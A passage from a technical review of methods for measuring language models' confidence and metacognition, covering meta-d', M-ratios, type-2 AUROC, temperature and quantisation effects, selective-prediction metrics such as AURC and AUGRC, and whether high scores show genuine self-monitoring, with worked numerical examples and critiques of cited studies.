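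The cut also makes it harder to interpret the effect of raising the scale's lower bound. Raising it from 0 to 60 lowered GPT-5.2's ratio from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.62 to 0.43. Dai and Wang rescale all ratings to run from 0 to 1, so a rating of 95 becomes 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but (95 − 60) / 40 = 0.875 on the 60–100 scale. If a model writes 95 regardless of the scale, the first rating counts as high confidence and the second doesn't. Part of the fall in the ratios could therefore come from the rescaling. But the ratings also bunched together, with the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's covering only 3.1% of the 60–100 scale, or little more than one point.

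The irregular ranges provide clearer evidence because their main result is a simple count. Multiples of five made up 89% to 97% of each model's ratings on the 0–100 scale, and still made up 69% to 83% on three ranges with unusual limits, such as 14 to 86. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 permitted numbers are multiples of five, but they made up 58% to 68% of the ratings. On that scale, 9% to 21% of the ratings were well outside the permitted range.

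A language model's tendency to state particular numbers can affect its confidence rating independently of the evidence behind the answer. The signal detection model can represent this tendency as unevenly spaced criteria, provided that the ratings still rise with the evidence. It can't represent a language model that writes 95 for some questions and 90 for others because the questions are worded differently.

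### Equal spread and the slope of the z-ROC

The usual version of meta-d' assumes that the evidence varies as much for A items as for B items. For open-ended answers, researchers can examine the related question of whether confidence varies as much among right answers as among wrong ones.

Suppose confidence in wrong answers follows a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_w, and confidence in right answers follows one with mean D and standard deviation σ_c. A cut at t gives

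z(H₂) = (D − t) / σ_c

z(F₂) = −t / σ_w

Eliminating t gives a straight line:

z(H₂) = D/σ_c + (σ_w/σ_c) × z(F₂)

The slope, s, is the spread of the wrong answers divided by the spread of the right ones. A slope below 1 means that confidence varies more among right answers. The index d_a, which the earlier section calculated from the slope and intercept of this line, is the distance between the means in units of an average spread:

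d_a = D / √[(σ_c² + σ_w²) / 2]

Unequal spreads don't invalidate the area, which equals Φ(d_a/√2) if both curves are normal. But they make type-2 d' depend on the cut, which is why Mistral scored higher at a strict cut and Llama-3-Base at a loose one in the earlier comparison. (A base model is trained only to continue text, without the further training to follow requests that an instruction-tuned model receives.) The pattern remains with the corrected marking. On TriviaQA, Cacioli found a slope of 0.78 and a d_a of 1.12 for Mistral, and a slope of 1.18 and a d_a of 1.47 for Llama-3-Base. At a strict cut that accepts 5% of the wrong answers, Mistral's type-2 d' is still slightly higher, 1.37 against 1.31, even though its area is smaller, 0.79 against 0.85.

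These slopes compare right answers with wrong ones, not A items with B items, so they don't show that ordinary meta-d' fails on two-choice tasks. They also depend on the analysis. An earlier analysis of three of the models, by the same author, gave Llama-3-Base slopes between 0.77 and 0.87, which would mean that its confidence varied more among right answers than among wrong ones, while the later slope of 1.18 means that it varied more among wrong ones.

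| TriviaQA, temperature 1.0 | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier analysis, slope of the line | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Earlier analysis, fitted ratio of spreads | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Later analysis, original marking | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Later analysis, corrected marking | 1.18 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The later analysis reused the answers collected for the earlier one, so new data can't explain the difference. Correcting the faulty marking hardly changed the slope for Llama-3-Base, so the marking can't explain it either. One analysis did not simply invert the ratio either, because that would have moved the slopes of the instruction-tuned models above 1 as well.

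The two analyses probably disagree because they placed the cuts between bins differently. The earlier one used bins of equal width, while the later one used eight bins with equal numbers of answers. Log-probabilities tend to cluster near zero, their maximum, with a long tail below. Equal-width bins therefore put many of the cuts among the few least confident answers, so the line describes a different part of the curve. The earlier analysis also fitted the two spreads directly and got 1.17 for Llama-3-Base, close to the later slope, so the disagreement already existed within that paper.

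If both distributions were normal, any set of cuts would give the same slope, apart from sampling error. The change from 0.78 to 1.18 therefore suggests that they aren't both normal. Cacioli supports the normal model by noting that the straight lines explain at least 98% of the variation in the points, but this is a weak test because both rates rise together along any ROC. The order of the four slopes was the same on Natural Questions, which suggests that they capture some real difference between the models. But the slope depends too much on the binning to be called a property of how a model represents right and wrong answers.

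### Temperature and the criterion

In an experiment with people, a researcher can shift the criterion by changing the rewards for each answer, while the evidence stays the same. In a two-choice task, a language model's temperature acts as noise rather than shifting the criterion, although it might seem to make the model's answers more or less cautious.

Let x be the log-probability of "B" minus the log-probability of "A" at a temperature of 1. At temperature T, the software draws "B" with probability

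P("B") = 1 / [1 + exp(−x/T)]

Adding random noise from a logistic distribution with scale T to x, and answering "B" whenever the total exceeds zero, gives exactly the same probability. A logistic distribution is bell-shaped, with slightly heavier tails than a normal one. The noise is as likely to push the total towards "A" as towards "B", so it lowers sensitivity without moving the criterion.

Suppose the film-review model's probabilities are accurate and it gets its d' of 1.68 by always choosing the more probable answer. Sampling at a temperature of 1 instead would reduce its accuracy from 80% to 72% and its d' to 1.18, but its c would remain zero.

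Temperature can also change the confidence values if the software reports probabilities after dividing the logits by the temperature. An option with a probability of 0.88 at temperature 1 would then have a probability of 0.98 at temperature 0.5 and 0.73 at temperature 2. If a researcher keeps the same numerical cuts, many answers will move across them. That looks like a change in the confidence criteria even if the order of the answers is the same.

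On open-ended questions, temperature also changes the answers themselves. In the earlier analysis, the type-2 area for Llama-3-Base rose from 0.75 at a temperature of 0.1 to 0.86 at 2.0, while accuracy fell. High temperatures add improbable answers, which are often wrong and have low log-probabilities, so the area can rise even if the model's confidence is no better at identifying its original errors.

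Some of the rise may also have come from the equal-width bins, which create many ties when log-probabilities cluster near zero at low temperatures. With bins that held equal numbers of answers, Cacioli found that normalised meta-I varied by only 0.01 to 0.03 between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 for three of four models, while accuracy fell. For Llama-3-Base it varied by 0.10. Temperature can therefore affect all three families of measures, and researchers should compare models' scores only when the sampling procedure was the same.

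### What noise means without random answers

Signal detection theory attributes errors to variation in the evidence. For a model that always picks the most probable token, all of this variation comes from differences between prompts.

The signal detection curves can still describe those differences, but d' then depends on the collection of questions as much as on the language model. Adding sarcastic reviews, for example, changes the shape of the curves without changing the model. Running 2,000 reviews ten times produces ten copies of the same 2,000 answers, so an analysis that treated them as 20,000 independent answers would give a confidence interval about three times too narrow.

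Deterministic answers also make the M-ratio easier to interpret in one case. If a model chooses the more probable of two words and the researcher uses that word's probability as its confidence, both come from the same number, so no noise can enter between them. Normal evidence curves with equal spread would then give an M-ratio of 1, apart from sampling error, and a clear departure from 1 would mean that the curves have another shape. A model generates stated ratings separately, so they can lose information even without randomness. For example, it may write 95 for answers whose probabilities differ widely.

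Researchers can introduce something closer to trial-to-trial noise by rewording each question, reordering its options or placing different text before the question. If the model's confidence varies nearly as much between wordings of the same question as between different questions, a single rating is a poor measure of its confidence in an answer. Earlier questions in the same conversation could also change how the model uses the confidence scale, which would violate the assumption of stable criteria. Starting a new conversation for each question, as Servajean and Servajean did, avoids this.

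### One model at two levels of precision

Quantisation stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits, which saves memory but slightly changes the model's calculations. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 TriviaQA questions at 16 bits per weight and at just under 6 bits per weight.

| Subject | M-ratio, compressed | M-ratio, 16 bits | Area, compressed | Area, 16 bits |
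|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

Arts went from the lowest M-ratio to the highest, but the order of the subjects by AUROC stayed the same. Cacioli concluded that quantisation restructures metacognitive efficiency, and recommended using AUROC when a model's numerical precision might change.

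The recommendation is sensible, but the ratios don't support the conclusion. The study sorted log-probabilities into eight bins and estimated meta-d' with the standard maximum-likelihood program, assuming equal spreads. But the questions were open-ended, so these are relabelled ratios like those Cacioli withdrew from the four-model study. The April version of the quantisation study still relies on them.

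In arts, for example, the relabelled d' fell from 0.89 to 0.56 while meta-d' rose from 0.54 to 0.86, so their average barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.71. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well at both precisions, but less of the separation was at the cut used for d' and more was at the other cuts. This was a small change in the shape of the curve, but it changed the ratio of meta-d' to d' a lot because meta-d' rose as d' fell.

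Chance may account for much of even that change. The model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, so two runs could differ even at the same precision. The study also reports that Science, which had the highest ratio at the compressed precision, had the lowest, 0.79, on an earlier set of questions at that precision. (Elsewhere it reports that Arts was lowest on both sets.) It gives a rank correlation of 0.00 between the ratios at the two precisions, while its ranks yield −0.2, but four subjects are too few for either value to mean much. The stable order of the areas is also limited evidence, because all four were between 0.643 and 0.680 at 16 bits.

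Cacioli originally aimed to find the subject with the weakest confidence and train the model on it, and chose Science based on the earlier ratios. Training doubled the difference in average log-probability between right and wrong answers, from 0.076 to 0.152, but did not raise meta-d'. A larger difference between the averages improves sensitivity only if the spread of the values doesn't grow to match it. None of the four registered predictions held.

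Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* that aggressive quantisation made reasoning models less accurate and lengthened the reasoning they wrote before answering. A confidence score that depends on the length of the reasoning may therefore need new cut points after quantisation.

### Length, wording and reasoning

The signal detection model assumes that one quantity determines both the answer and the confidence, but token probabilities also depend on how the language model words the answer. A language model that gives John F. Kennedy a probability of 0.9 might split it equally among "Kennedy", "JFK" and the full name, so whichever it writes will have a confidence of 0.3. An equally certain answer with only one usual name would get 0.9. This lowers the type-2 area if correct answers with several names rank below wrong answers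 with one.

Answer length can affect confidence even after normalisation, because long answers often contain predictable filler words that raise the average token probability.

If the marking also depends on length, confidence can seem informative when it isn't. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, describe such spurious interactions in evaluations that use AUROC. Suppose a model gives 500 short answers and 500 long ones and gets 70% of each right. Every short answer has high confidence and every long one has low confidence, so confidence has no relation to correctness. A scorer that misses 40% of the correct long answers will produce these counts:

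| | Short, high confidence | Long, low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marked right | 350 | 210 |
| Marked wrong | 150 | 290 |

The type-2 hit rate is 350 / 560 = 0.625 and the false-alarm rate is 150 / 440 = 0.341, which gives an area of 0.64. With correct marking, the area would be 0.50. Comparing only answers of similar length would also give 0.50, even with the faulty marks.

Something similar seems to have happened to Mistral, whose answers were apparently the wordiest in the four-model study. When Cacioli corrected the marking, Mistral's measured accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, but its area fell from 0.855 to 0.792. The areas of the other three models rose slightly, so Mistral's went from the largest of the four to the third largest. People who checked a further sample found that 18% of the answers the corrected scorer rejected were correct, so it is still imperfect.

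Reasoning before the answer causes a different problem for token probabilities. Once a model has written "so the total is 42", the probability of 42 as its final answer will usually be close to 1, whether or not the calculation was right. The probability then mostly reflects the answer's agreement with the reasoning. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* reports that reasoning raised accuracy but made confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, both when the model was prompted to reason and when it had learned to in training.

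The reasoning can still contain useful evidence. In the study of small models, Cacioli found that a model trained to reason stated lower confidence after longer reasoning, with a rank correlation of −0.41. Allowing for question difficulty weakened the correlation only to −0.36. The length of the reasoning might reflect the model's uncertainty, or features of the question that the difficulty measure missed. A researcher could test whether length adds information beyond the stated confidence by checking whether it predicts correctness among answers with the same rating.

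A model that reasons between giving its answer and rating its confidence can have an M-ratio above 1, but its AUROC is still valid. If one model rates its answer immediately and another checks its work first, though, comparing their AUROCs measures the procedures as well as the models.

Errors within a long answer can also depend on one another. The same long-form study found that early mistakes made later ones more likely, and that accuracy fell somewhat as the text grew. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole texts. Confidence also ranked whole lines better than it ranked the smallest units within them, so the choice of unit could change the score.

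### Checks to run before fitting a model

In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) proposes a screening test based on counts of right and wrong answers given with high and low confidence. It flags models that have high confidence in at least 95% of their wrong answers, that have low confidence in at least half of their right answers, or that have high confidence more often when wrong than when right. The verdicts can be unstable, since only 6 of 20 reproduced reliably on half the items. The counts still reveal many problems, and together with the failures described above, these problems suggest the following checks.

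1. **Remove refusals and missing ratings, and report how many there were.** The first version of Cacioli's paper described DeepSeek-R1's confidence as inverted because the software had recorded 71 refusals as confident answers and the scorer had marked them wrong. In another dataset, the software had inserted a rating of 50 for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 answers because it couldn't find a number.

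2. **List every rating the model used, with its frequency and the proportion correct.** If nearly all the answers have one rating, the fit can't test the shape of the curve. If the proportion correct falls as the rating rises, the labels may be reversed or the model may be using them inconsistently.

3. **Count the errors.** Gemini 3.1 Pro was confident in 23 of its 24 errors in Cacioli's two-choice test. Even 24 out of 24 would have been too few to establish blanket confidence by the paper's standard, which requires at least 35 errors.

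4. **Try several cuts and ways of binning.** In Cacioli's data on stated confidence, most models failed the screen with a cut at 50 and passed with one at 90 or 95. Splitting each model's ratings at the median was no solution, because the verdicts depended on which side the tied ratings went. If the z-ROC slope also changes with the cuts, a single d' or d_a is a poor summary.

5. **Mark a sample by hand and compare answers of similar length.** If the area falls sharply within bands of similar length, confidence may mainly be tracking length.

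6. **Repeat the test with the same settings.** For sampled answers, a second run shows how much the scores vary by chance. For deterministic answers, rewording the questions serves a similar purpose. A difference between temperatures, precisions or scales needs to be larger than this variation.

7. **On a two-choice task, calculate the M-ratio from token probabilities first.** The model should always choose the more probable answer. If the ratio is clearly different from 1, the evidence doesn't fit the standard curves, and a ratio of 1 is not a reliable ceiling for the model's stated confidence either.

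## Which measure predicts how useful the confidence is

A clinic that passes doubtful answers to a doctor cares about metacognitive sensitivity, while a developer who wants to improve a model's confidence ratings cares about metacognitive efficiency. The model that scores highest on one measure may not score highest on the other.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 two-choice questions without response bias, then withhold the 500 answers they are least confident in. The strong model has a d' of 3 but an M-ratio of 0.5, so its meta-d' is 1.5. The weak model has a d' of 1 and an M-ratio of 1. The signal detection model predicts the following results.

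| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| M-ratio | 0.5 | 1 |
| Type-2 area | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Errors in all 1,000 answers | 67 | 309 |
| Errors in the 500 most confident answers | 12 | 103 |

The weak model has the ideal M-ratio, but it lets through more than eight times as many errors as the strong model. Most of this difference comes from accuracy. Even if the strong model withheld 500 answers at random, about 33 errors would remain, a third of the weak model's number. The clinic therefore needs to know the accuracy and the type-2 area, but not the M-ratio.

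The developer learns more from the M-ratio. If the strong model's ratings reflected all the evidence behind its answers, about 1 error would remain instead of 12, so improving its confidence ratings could help. The weak model's ratings already reflect all the evidence behind its answers, so the model has to get better at the task or find new evidence after answering.

Efficiency can also help predict sensitivity on a new task. In Servajean and Servajean's experiments, DeepSeek had an M-ratio of 0.69 on the sentiment task. Multiplying that by its d' of 1.26 on the missing-words task gives a predicted meta-d' of 0.87, and the actual value was 0.89. The same calculation predicts 1.12 for Mistral, whose actual value was 0.86, so the method is not reliable. For DeepSeek, though, it works much better than assuming that the type-2 area would stay the same.

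### Accuracy, coverage and risk

Selective prediction means accepting the answers above a confidence cutoff and withholding or referring the rest. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, a 2024 paper on estimating these measures, also allows graded losses instead of right or wrong, which would suit partly correct answers.

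The film reviews have three possible cuts.

| Confidence accepted | Coverage | Accuracy | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 33% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| High and medium | 69% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| All | 100% | 80.0% | 20.0% |

The accuracy-coverage curve plots accuracy against coverage, and the risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Unlike the type-2 ROC, both curves depend on the model's overall accuracy.

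The usual summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, where lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the calculation for N answers sorted from most to least confident:

AURC = (1/N) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)

R₁ is the error rate of the single most confident answer, R₂ is that of the top two, and so on. For the film reviews, with ties broken at random, the AURC is 0.123. Confidence unrelated to correctness would give 0.200 on average, which is the overall error rate, and confidence that ranked every correct answer above every error would give 0.021.

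An error near the top of the list counts in almost all of these rates and makes up a large part of the early ones. With 2,000 answers, an error in first place adds about 12 times as much to the AURC as one in the middle. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to this weighting. In one of their comparisons on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the AURC was better for the method that had both lower accuracy and a worse ranking of its answers. A few confident errors out of 446 caused this, and the photographs behind such errors were often ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A faulty answer key could distort a language model's AURC in the same way.

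Excess AURC, which *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports for language models, is the measured AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking. It still depends on accuracy, even though the subtraction is meant to remove that influence. Useless confidence has an excess AURC of 0.179 at 80% accuracy and 0.049 at 95%.

Traub and colleagues propose a different correction. At each cut they divide the accepted errors by the number of all questions instead of the number of accepted answers. The area under the resulting curve is the AUGRC, where G stands for "generalized":

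AUGRC = (1 − type-2 area) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

For the film reviews, the AUGRC is 0.331 × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2² = 0.073, compared with 0.100 for useless confidence and 0.020 for perfect confidence. Under this measure, an error ranked first by confidence counts only twice as much as one ranked in the middle. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of computing confidence on six image datasets. Replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets.

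The formula is also a reason to report the ordinary type-2 area. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, readers can calculate the AUGRC from that area and the accuracy.

### One cut or all of them

A good type-2 area doesn't guarantee a good result at a particular confidence threshold, because the area averages over all thresholds. Suppose two models each get 800 of 1,000 questions right. The first gives its highest confidence to 320 of its right answers and a single lower confidence to all its other answers. The second gives its lowest confidence to 80 of its wrong answers and a single higher confidence to all its other answers.

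| | Recognises some right answers | Recognises some errors |
|---|---|---|
| Type-2 area | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AUGRC | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| AURC | 0.093 | 0.133 |
| Errors in the 320 most confident answers | 0 | 42 |
| Errors in the 920 most confident answers | 176 | 120 |

The model that recognises right answers is better for a user who wants to automate only the safest third of cases, but the other model is better for a user who can check only 8% of the answers. The type-2 area and the AUGRC don't distinguish between the two models, while the AURC ranks the first one higher.

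According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the AURC estimates the selective risk to expect if coverage is picked at random, with every level equally likely. That may be a reasonable assumption for a researcher who doesn't know how people will use a method. A clinic with enough doctors to review 30% of cases already knows its coverage, so it should compare models by their selective risk at 70%.

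A model trained to say "I don't know" produces only one coverage and one risk, because it has no confidence value to vary. To compare such a model with an ordinary one, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the ordinary model's confidence threshold until both models have the same coverage, then compares their risks.

Looking at only one cut gives a noisier estimate. If the strong model's 500 accepted answers contain 12 errors, the selective risk is 2.4%, with a 95% interval from about 1.4% to 4.1%. Choosing the cut that looks best on the answers used to estimate the risk would also make the estimate too low, so the cut should come from a separate set of marked answers.

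### When the number itself matters

None of these results depend on calibration, because they use only the ranking of answers by confidence. Calibration becomes necessary when someone applies a fixed threshold to the stated confidence or uses it to calculate an expected loss.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the theory to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for weighing errors against rejections. If a referral always produces the right answer, and accepting a correct answer costs nothing, the rule is to accept an answer when

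probability correct > 1 − (cost of a referral / cost of an error)

If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, the confidence threshold is 90%. In the earlier film review example, the three confidence levels had two sets of percentages in the same order, one calibrated and one overconfident.

| Percentages for high, medium and low | Answers accepted | Errors accepted | Referrals | Total cost |
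|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92, 80, 67 | 656 | 52 | 1,344 | 1,864 |
| 99, 98, 97 | 2,000 | 400 | 0 | 4,000 |

Referring every review would cost 2,000, so using the overconfident numbers is worse than having no model, even though both rows have a type-2 area of 0.669. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) applies this kind of decision rule to language models, using stated utilities, and notes that its results trace a different curve from the usual risk-coverage curve.

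Someone with graded answers can avoid the problem by choosing the confidence threshold that gives an acceptable risk on those answers, whatever its numerical value. The threshold must then work on new questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* tests this using target calibration error. It sets a range of target risks, tunes the threshold to each one, and averages the gaps between the target risks and the risks on the test set. For anyone who has promised an error rate below 5%, this is more relevant than the usual calibration error, which covers the whole range of confidence.

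### Four models at half coverage

The most direct evidence on language models comes from the third version of Cacioli's four-model study. He ranked each model's TriviaQA answers by their length-normalised log-probability and accepted the top half. The last column, calculated for this report, is each gain divided by the largest gain possible with perfect confidence.

| Model | Normalised meta-I | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, top half | Gain in points | Share of possible gain |
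|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 0.300 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 26.3 | 55% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.263 | 58.4% | 82.8% | 24.4 | 59% |
| Gemma-2 | 0.151 | 62.7% | 80.1% | 17.4 | 47% |

Mistral had a normalised meta-I of 0.206. Cacioli reports that the gains of all four models followed the order of their meta-I exactly, which puts Mistral's gain between those of Gemma and Llama-3-Instruct. (Two remarks in the paper conflict with this. One says that Mistral benefits most, and the other gives a rank correlation of 0.80. Both seem to be left over from the version with faulty marking.)

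The gains are large enough to change the models' ranking. Gemma is the most accurate of the three models in the table when they answer every question, but Llama-3-Instruct overtakes it when each model gives only the half of its answers it is most confident in.

The exact match between gains and meta-I is weaker evidence than it looks. Four models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24. The type-2 area ranks the models in the same order, so the result gives no reason to prefer meta-I over it. Less accurate models also tended to gain more (the rank correlation between accuracy and gain is −0.8), partly because they have more errors to remove. Cacioli argues that accuracy matters less here because he measures each gain within one model, but how much a model can gain still depends on its accuracy. When each gain is measured as a share of the largest gain possible for that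 model, Llama-3-Instruct ranks above Llama-3-Base, and the order no longer matches meta-I exactly.

Gains in accuracy points can be misleading. Of the two invented models, the weak one gains 10 points by withholding half its answers and the strong one gains only 4, although the strong model ends up with far fewer errors.

### Choosing between two models

Confidence can also help a program choose which of several models' answers to use. Trinh, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, tested this using meta-d' with image classifiers and with models that match images to text. For each image, a learning program called a contextual bandit received two models' confidence in their answers and their recent meta-d'. It chose one model's answer, then adjusted its weights using the correct label. The researchers recalculated meta-d' every 50 images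 from the latest 100.

After 1,000 images, each of four pairs of classifiers was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than its better model. One pair had been 0.2 points less accurate than its better model after 700 images. The two pairs of image-and-text models, which were already very accurate, gained 0.1 and 1.0 points after 4,000 images.

These gains can't be credited to meta-d', because Trinh and colleagues didn't run the program without it. Raw confidence and the correct labels might have been enough. There are also reasons to doubt that meta-d' contributed much:

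- The images belonged to more than two categories, so meta-d' had no two-choice task behind it.
- A model that is right 98.4% of the time makes only one or two errors in 100 images, far too few for a stable fit.
- The program scored each model by a weighted sum of the four numbers. A high meta-d' could therefore make it favour a model in general, but couldn't make it pay more attention to that model's confidence, which is the main reason to measure sensitivity.

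The program also needs the correct label after every choice, which is rarely available when people use a model for real work.

### People who take advice

A person who takes advice from an AI system has to decide each time whether to follow it. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out how much the system's metacognitive sensitivity should help. In the simplest case, the person is right with a fixed probability c and the AI with probability θ. The AI's confidence, on a log-odds scale, follows two normal curves for right and wrong answers whose means lie d standard deviations apart. A person who knows all this follows the AI only when its confidence makes it more likely to be right than they are. Their accuracy is then

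c × [θ Φ(r) + (1 − θ) Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(c) − logit(θ)] / d − d/2

where logit(p) is the log-odds of p. The first term covers the questions on which the person relies on their own judgement, and the second covers the AI's correct answers that they accept.

Li and Steyvers then tested 110 people on 100 trials each. Participants watched moving dots in four colours and said which colour was most common, then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence and could change their own answer. Each person received advice from one of five AIs. Participants averaged 55% correct before the advice, and the predictions in the table use the formula with c = 0.55.

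| AI's accuracy | AI's type-2 area | Predicted accuracy after advice | Observed accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The less accurate AI with an area of 0.99 helped people more than the AIs that were right 66% of the time but had areas of 0.89 or less. This is good evidence that sensitivity can make up for lower accuracy, because the researchers set both properties. But the participants saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn what the AI's confidence meant. Chatbot users usually get no such feedback, so calibration would matter more to them. Sensitivity also stops mattering when the person can only guess, since they should always follow the AI in that case.

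Such reversals may be uncommon among real models, because the more accurate model is usually the more sensitive one too. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and type-2 area across 102 variants of older language models on a reading test.

*Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025), a perspective article without new data, argues that AI systems should tell users how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. It notes that a meta-d' of 3.2 would mean nothing to most people, and suggests that the M-ratio may be easier to understand because users can compare it with an ideal value of 1. But the weak model's perfect M-ratio could lead users to trust it, when about one in five of its answers is wrong even in the half it is more confident about. A statement such as "when this model is highly confident, it is right 92% of the time" would be safer. The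 article calls for tests of whether telling users how well confidence tracks accuracy helps them more than just telling them the system's accuracy. It also warns that people whose trust is well placed may still not combine the advice with their own judgement in the best way.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in the experiment was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. This is selective prediction, so the most relevant measures are the AI's risk on the automated cases at the chosen confidence threshold and the accuracy of the people who handle the rest.

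### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Task format | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| How well does confidence separate right answers from wrong ones? | Any task with answers marked right or wrong | Type-2 area, reported with accuracy and the share of ties |
| How many errors get through at a known cut? | Any | Selective risk at that coverage |
| Which model is better if nobody has chosen the cut? | Any | AUGRC, with the whole risk-coverage curve |
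| Can users apply a threshold or a cost to the stated number? | Any, with confidence as a percentage | Calibration error, and the cost of the resulting decisions |
| Do the ratings leave out evidence behind the answer? | Two alternatives, preferably with a d' above 1 | M-ratio, reported with d' and meta-d' |
| How much does confidence reduce uncertainty about correctness? | Any | Meta-I corrected for chance, with the type-2 area to show direction |
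| Which system helps people decide? | Any | People's accuracy with and without the advice |

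## What a high score shows about a system that is not human

A clinic can act on a model's confidence without knowing how the model produces it. People also treat a high score as evidence about the system itself, but they disagree about what it shows.

Some researchers leave open whether a model with a high score monitors itself or merely mimics people who do. Servajean and Servajean, for example, call their approach instrumental, meaning that they care whether confidence ratings reliably predict performance.

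Others take a high score as a sign that the system monitors its own states. In their survey, Liu and colleagues divide metacognition into monitoring, such as judging one's own uncertainty, and control, such as changing strategy in response to that judgment. On this view, a model's confidence is low because something inside the model detects that the answer has weak support.

A third explanation is that the model has learned which questions usually get wrong answers. Its training text contains many clues about which subjects people find hard, and later training on graded answers could add clues about its own weak subjects. The model could then assign low confidence to its answer to every question about obscure treaties, however it arrived at that answer.

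The measures can't separate these explanations because they use only the counts of right and wrong answers at each confidence level. Suppose a program copies the film-review model's answers but reports high confidence for blunt reviews, medium for mixed ones and low for sarcastic ones. If 92%, 80% and 67% of the answers to those types are right, and each type is as common as the matching confidence level was, the program will produce the same table as the model, and so the same type-2 area (0.669), M-ratio (0.71) and meta-I (0.047 bits). A larger test would make these figures more precise but wouldn't show where the confidence came from.

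### The same dispute about animals

Animals can't report confidence in words, so psychologists have used an opt-out test, which Ackerman (2025) describes in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. The animal does a perceptual or memory task of varying difficulty and may decline any trial. If it declines mostly hard trials and does better on the ones it accepts, it seems to be acting on its own uncertainty.

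The standard objection is that the animal may decline certain stimuli only because it has learned that they seldom lead to a reward. Its choice would then show nothing about monitoring.

Researchers can answer this by keeping the difficulty constant. In a moving-dots task, they can fix the share of dots that move together while varying the individual dots on every trial. If the animal still tends to decline the trials it would have got wrong, it must be using information specific to each trial. That information could still be a simple signal of how strong the evidence was, so the result doesn't show that the animal is aware of being uncertain.

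Language models make the dispute harder to settle in one way, because they have been trained on far more information about which questions are difficult than any animal could learn in a laboratory. But researchers can read a model's internal state, change it and run the same question again.

### A predictor that sees only the question

The most direct check on the question-difficulty explanation is to train a separate classifier to predict, from the text of the question alone, whether the model will be right. A researcher marks the model's answers to a set of questions and uses the questions and marks as training data. The researcher then compares how well the classifier and the model's confidence predict correctness on new questions.

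Suppose a model answers 1,000 new questions, and the classifier sorts them into "probably right" and "probably wrong".

| Classifier's prediction | Right answers | With high confidence | Wrong answers | With high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably right | 540 | 480 | 60 | 36 |
| Probably wrong | 240 | 120 | 160 | 48 |

The model's confidence has an area of 0.64 within the first row and 0.60 within the second, so it carries information that the classifier does not get from the question. These within-row results matter more than the classifier's slightly larger overall area, which is 0.71 compared with the model's 0.69.

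The classifier has to learn from this model's errors. A general difficulty rating would miss subjects on which this model is unusually weak, and researchers would then credit the model's confidence with information they could have got from the question. A weak classifier causes the same problem, so if the classifier doesn't match the model's confidence, that shows little unless the researcher has tried hard to build a good classifier.

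A second control uses another model, which is given the question and the first model's answer and reports its own confidence that the answer is right. This tests whether any reader of the answer could have judged it equally well. Ackerman cites earlier work that defines introspection by contrasting information available only to the model with information available to a third party. The second model should be about as accurate as the first, because a much stronger one could produce the correct answer itself and compare the first model's answer with it.

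*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model given its earlier prompt and answer as text recomputes the internal state it had when it wrote the answer. A fresh copy of the same model is therefore not an outside observer.

Comparing a model with a second one also helps to interpret M-ratios above 1. If the first model's ratio is high because it looked up facts before rating its answers, a second model given the same answers and search results might rate them just as accurately. The high ratio would then show that looking up facts improves the ratings, and would be poor evidence of self-monitoring.

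### When the answer and the confidence share one number

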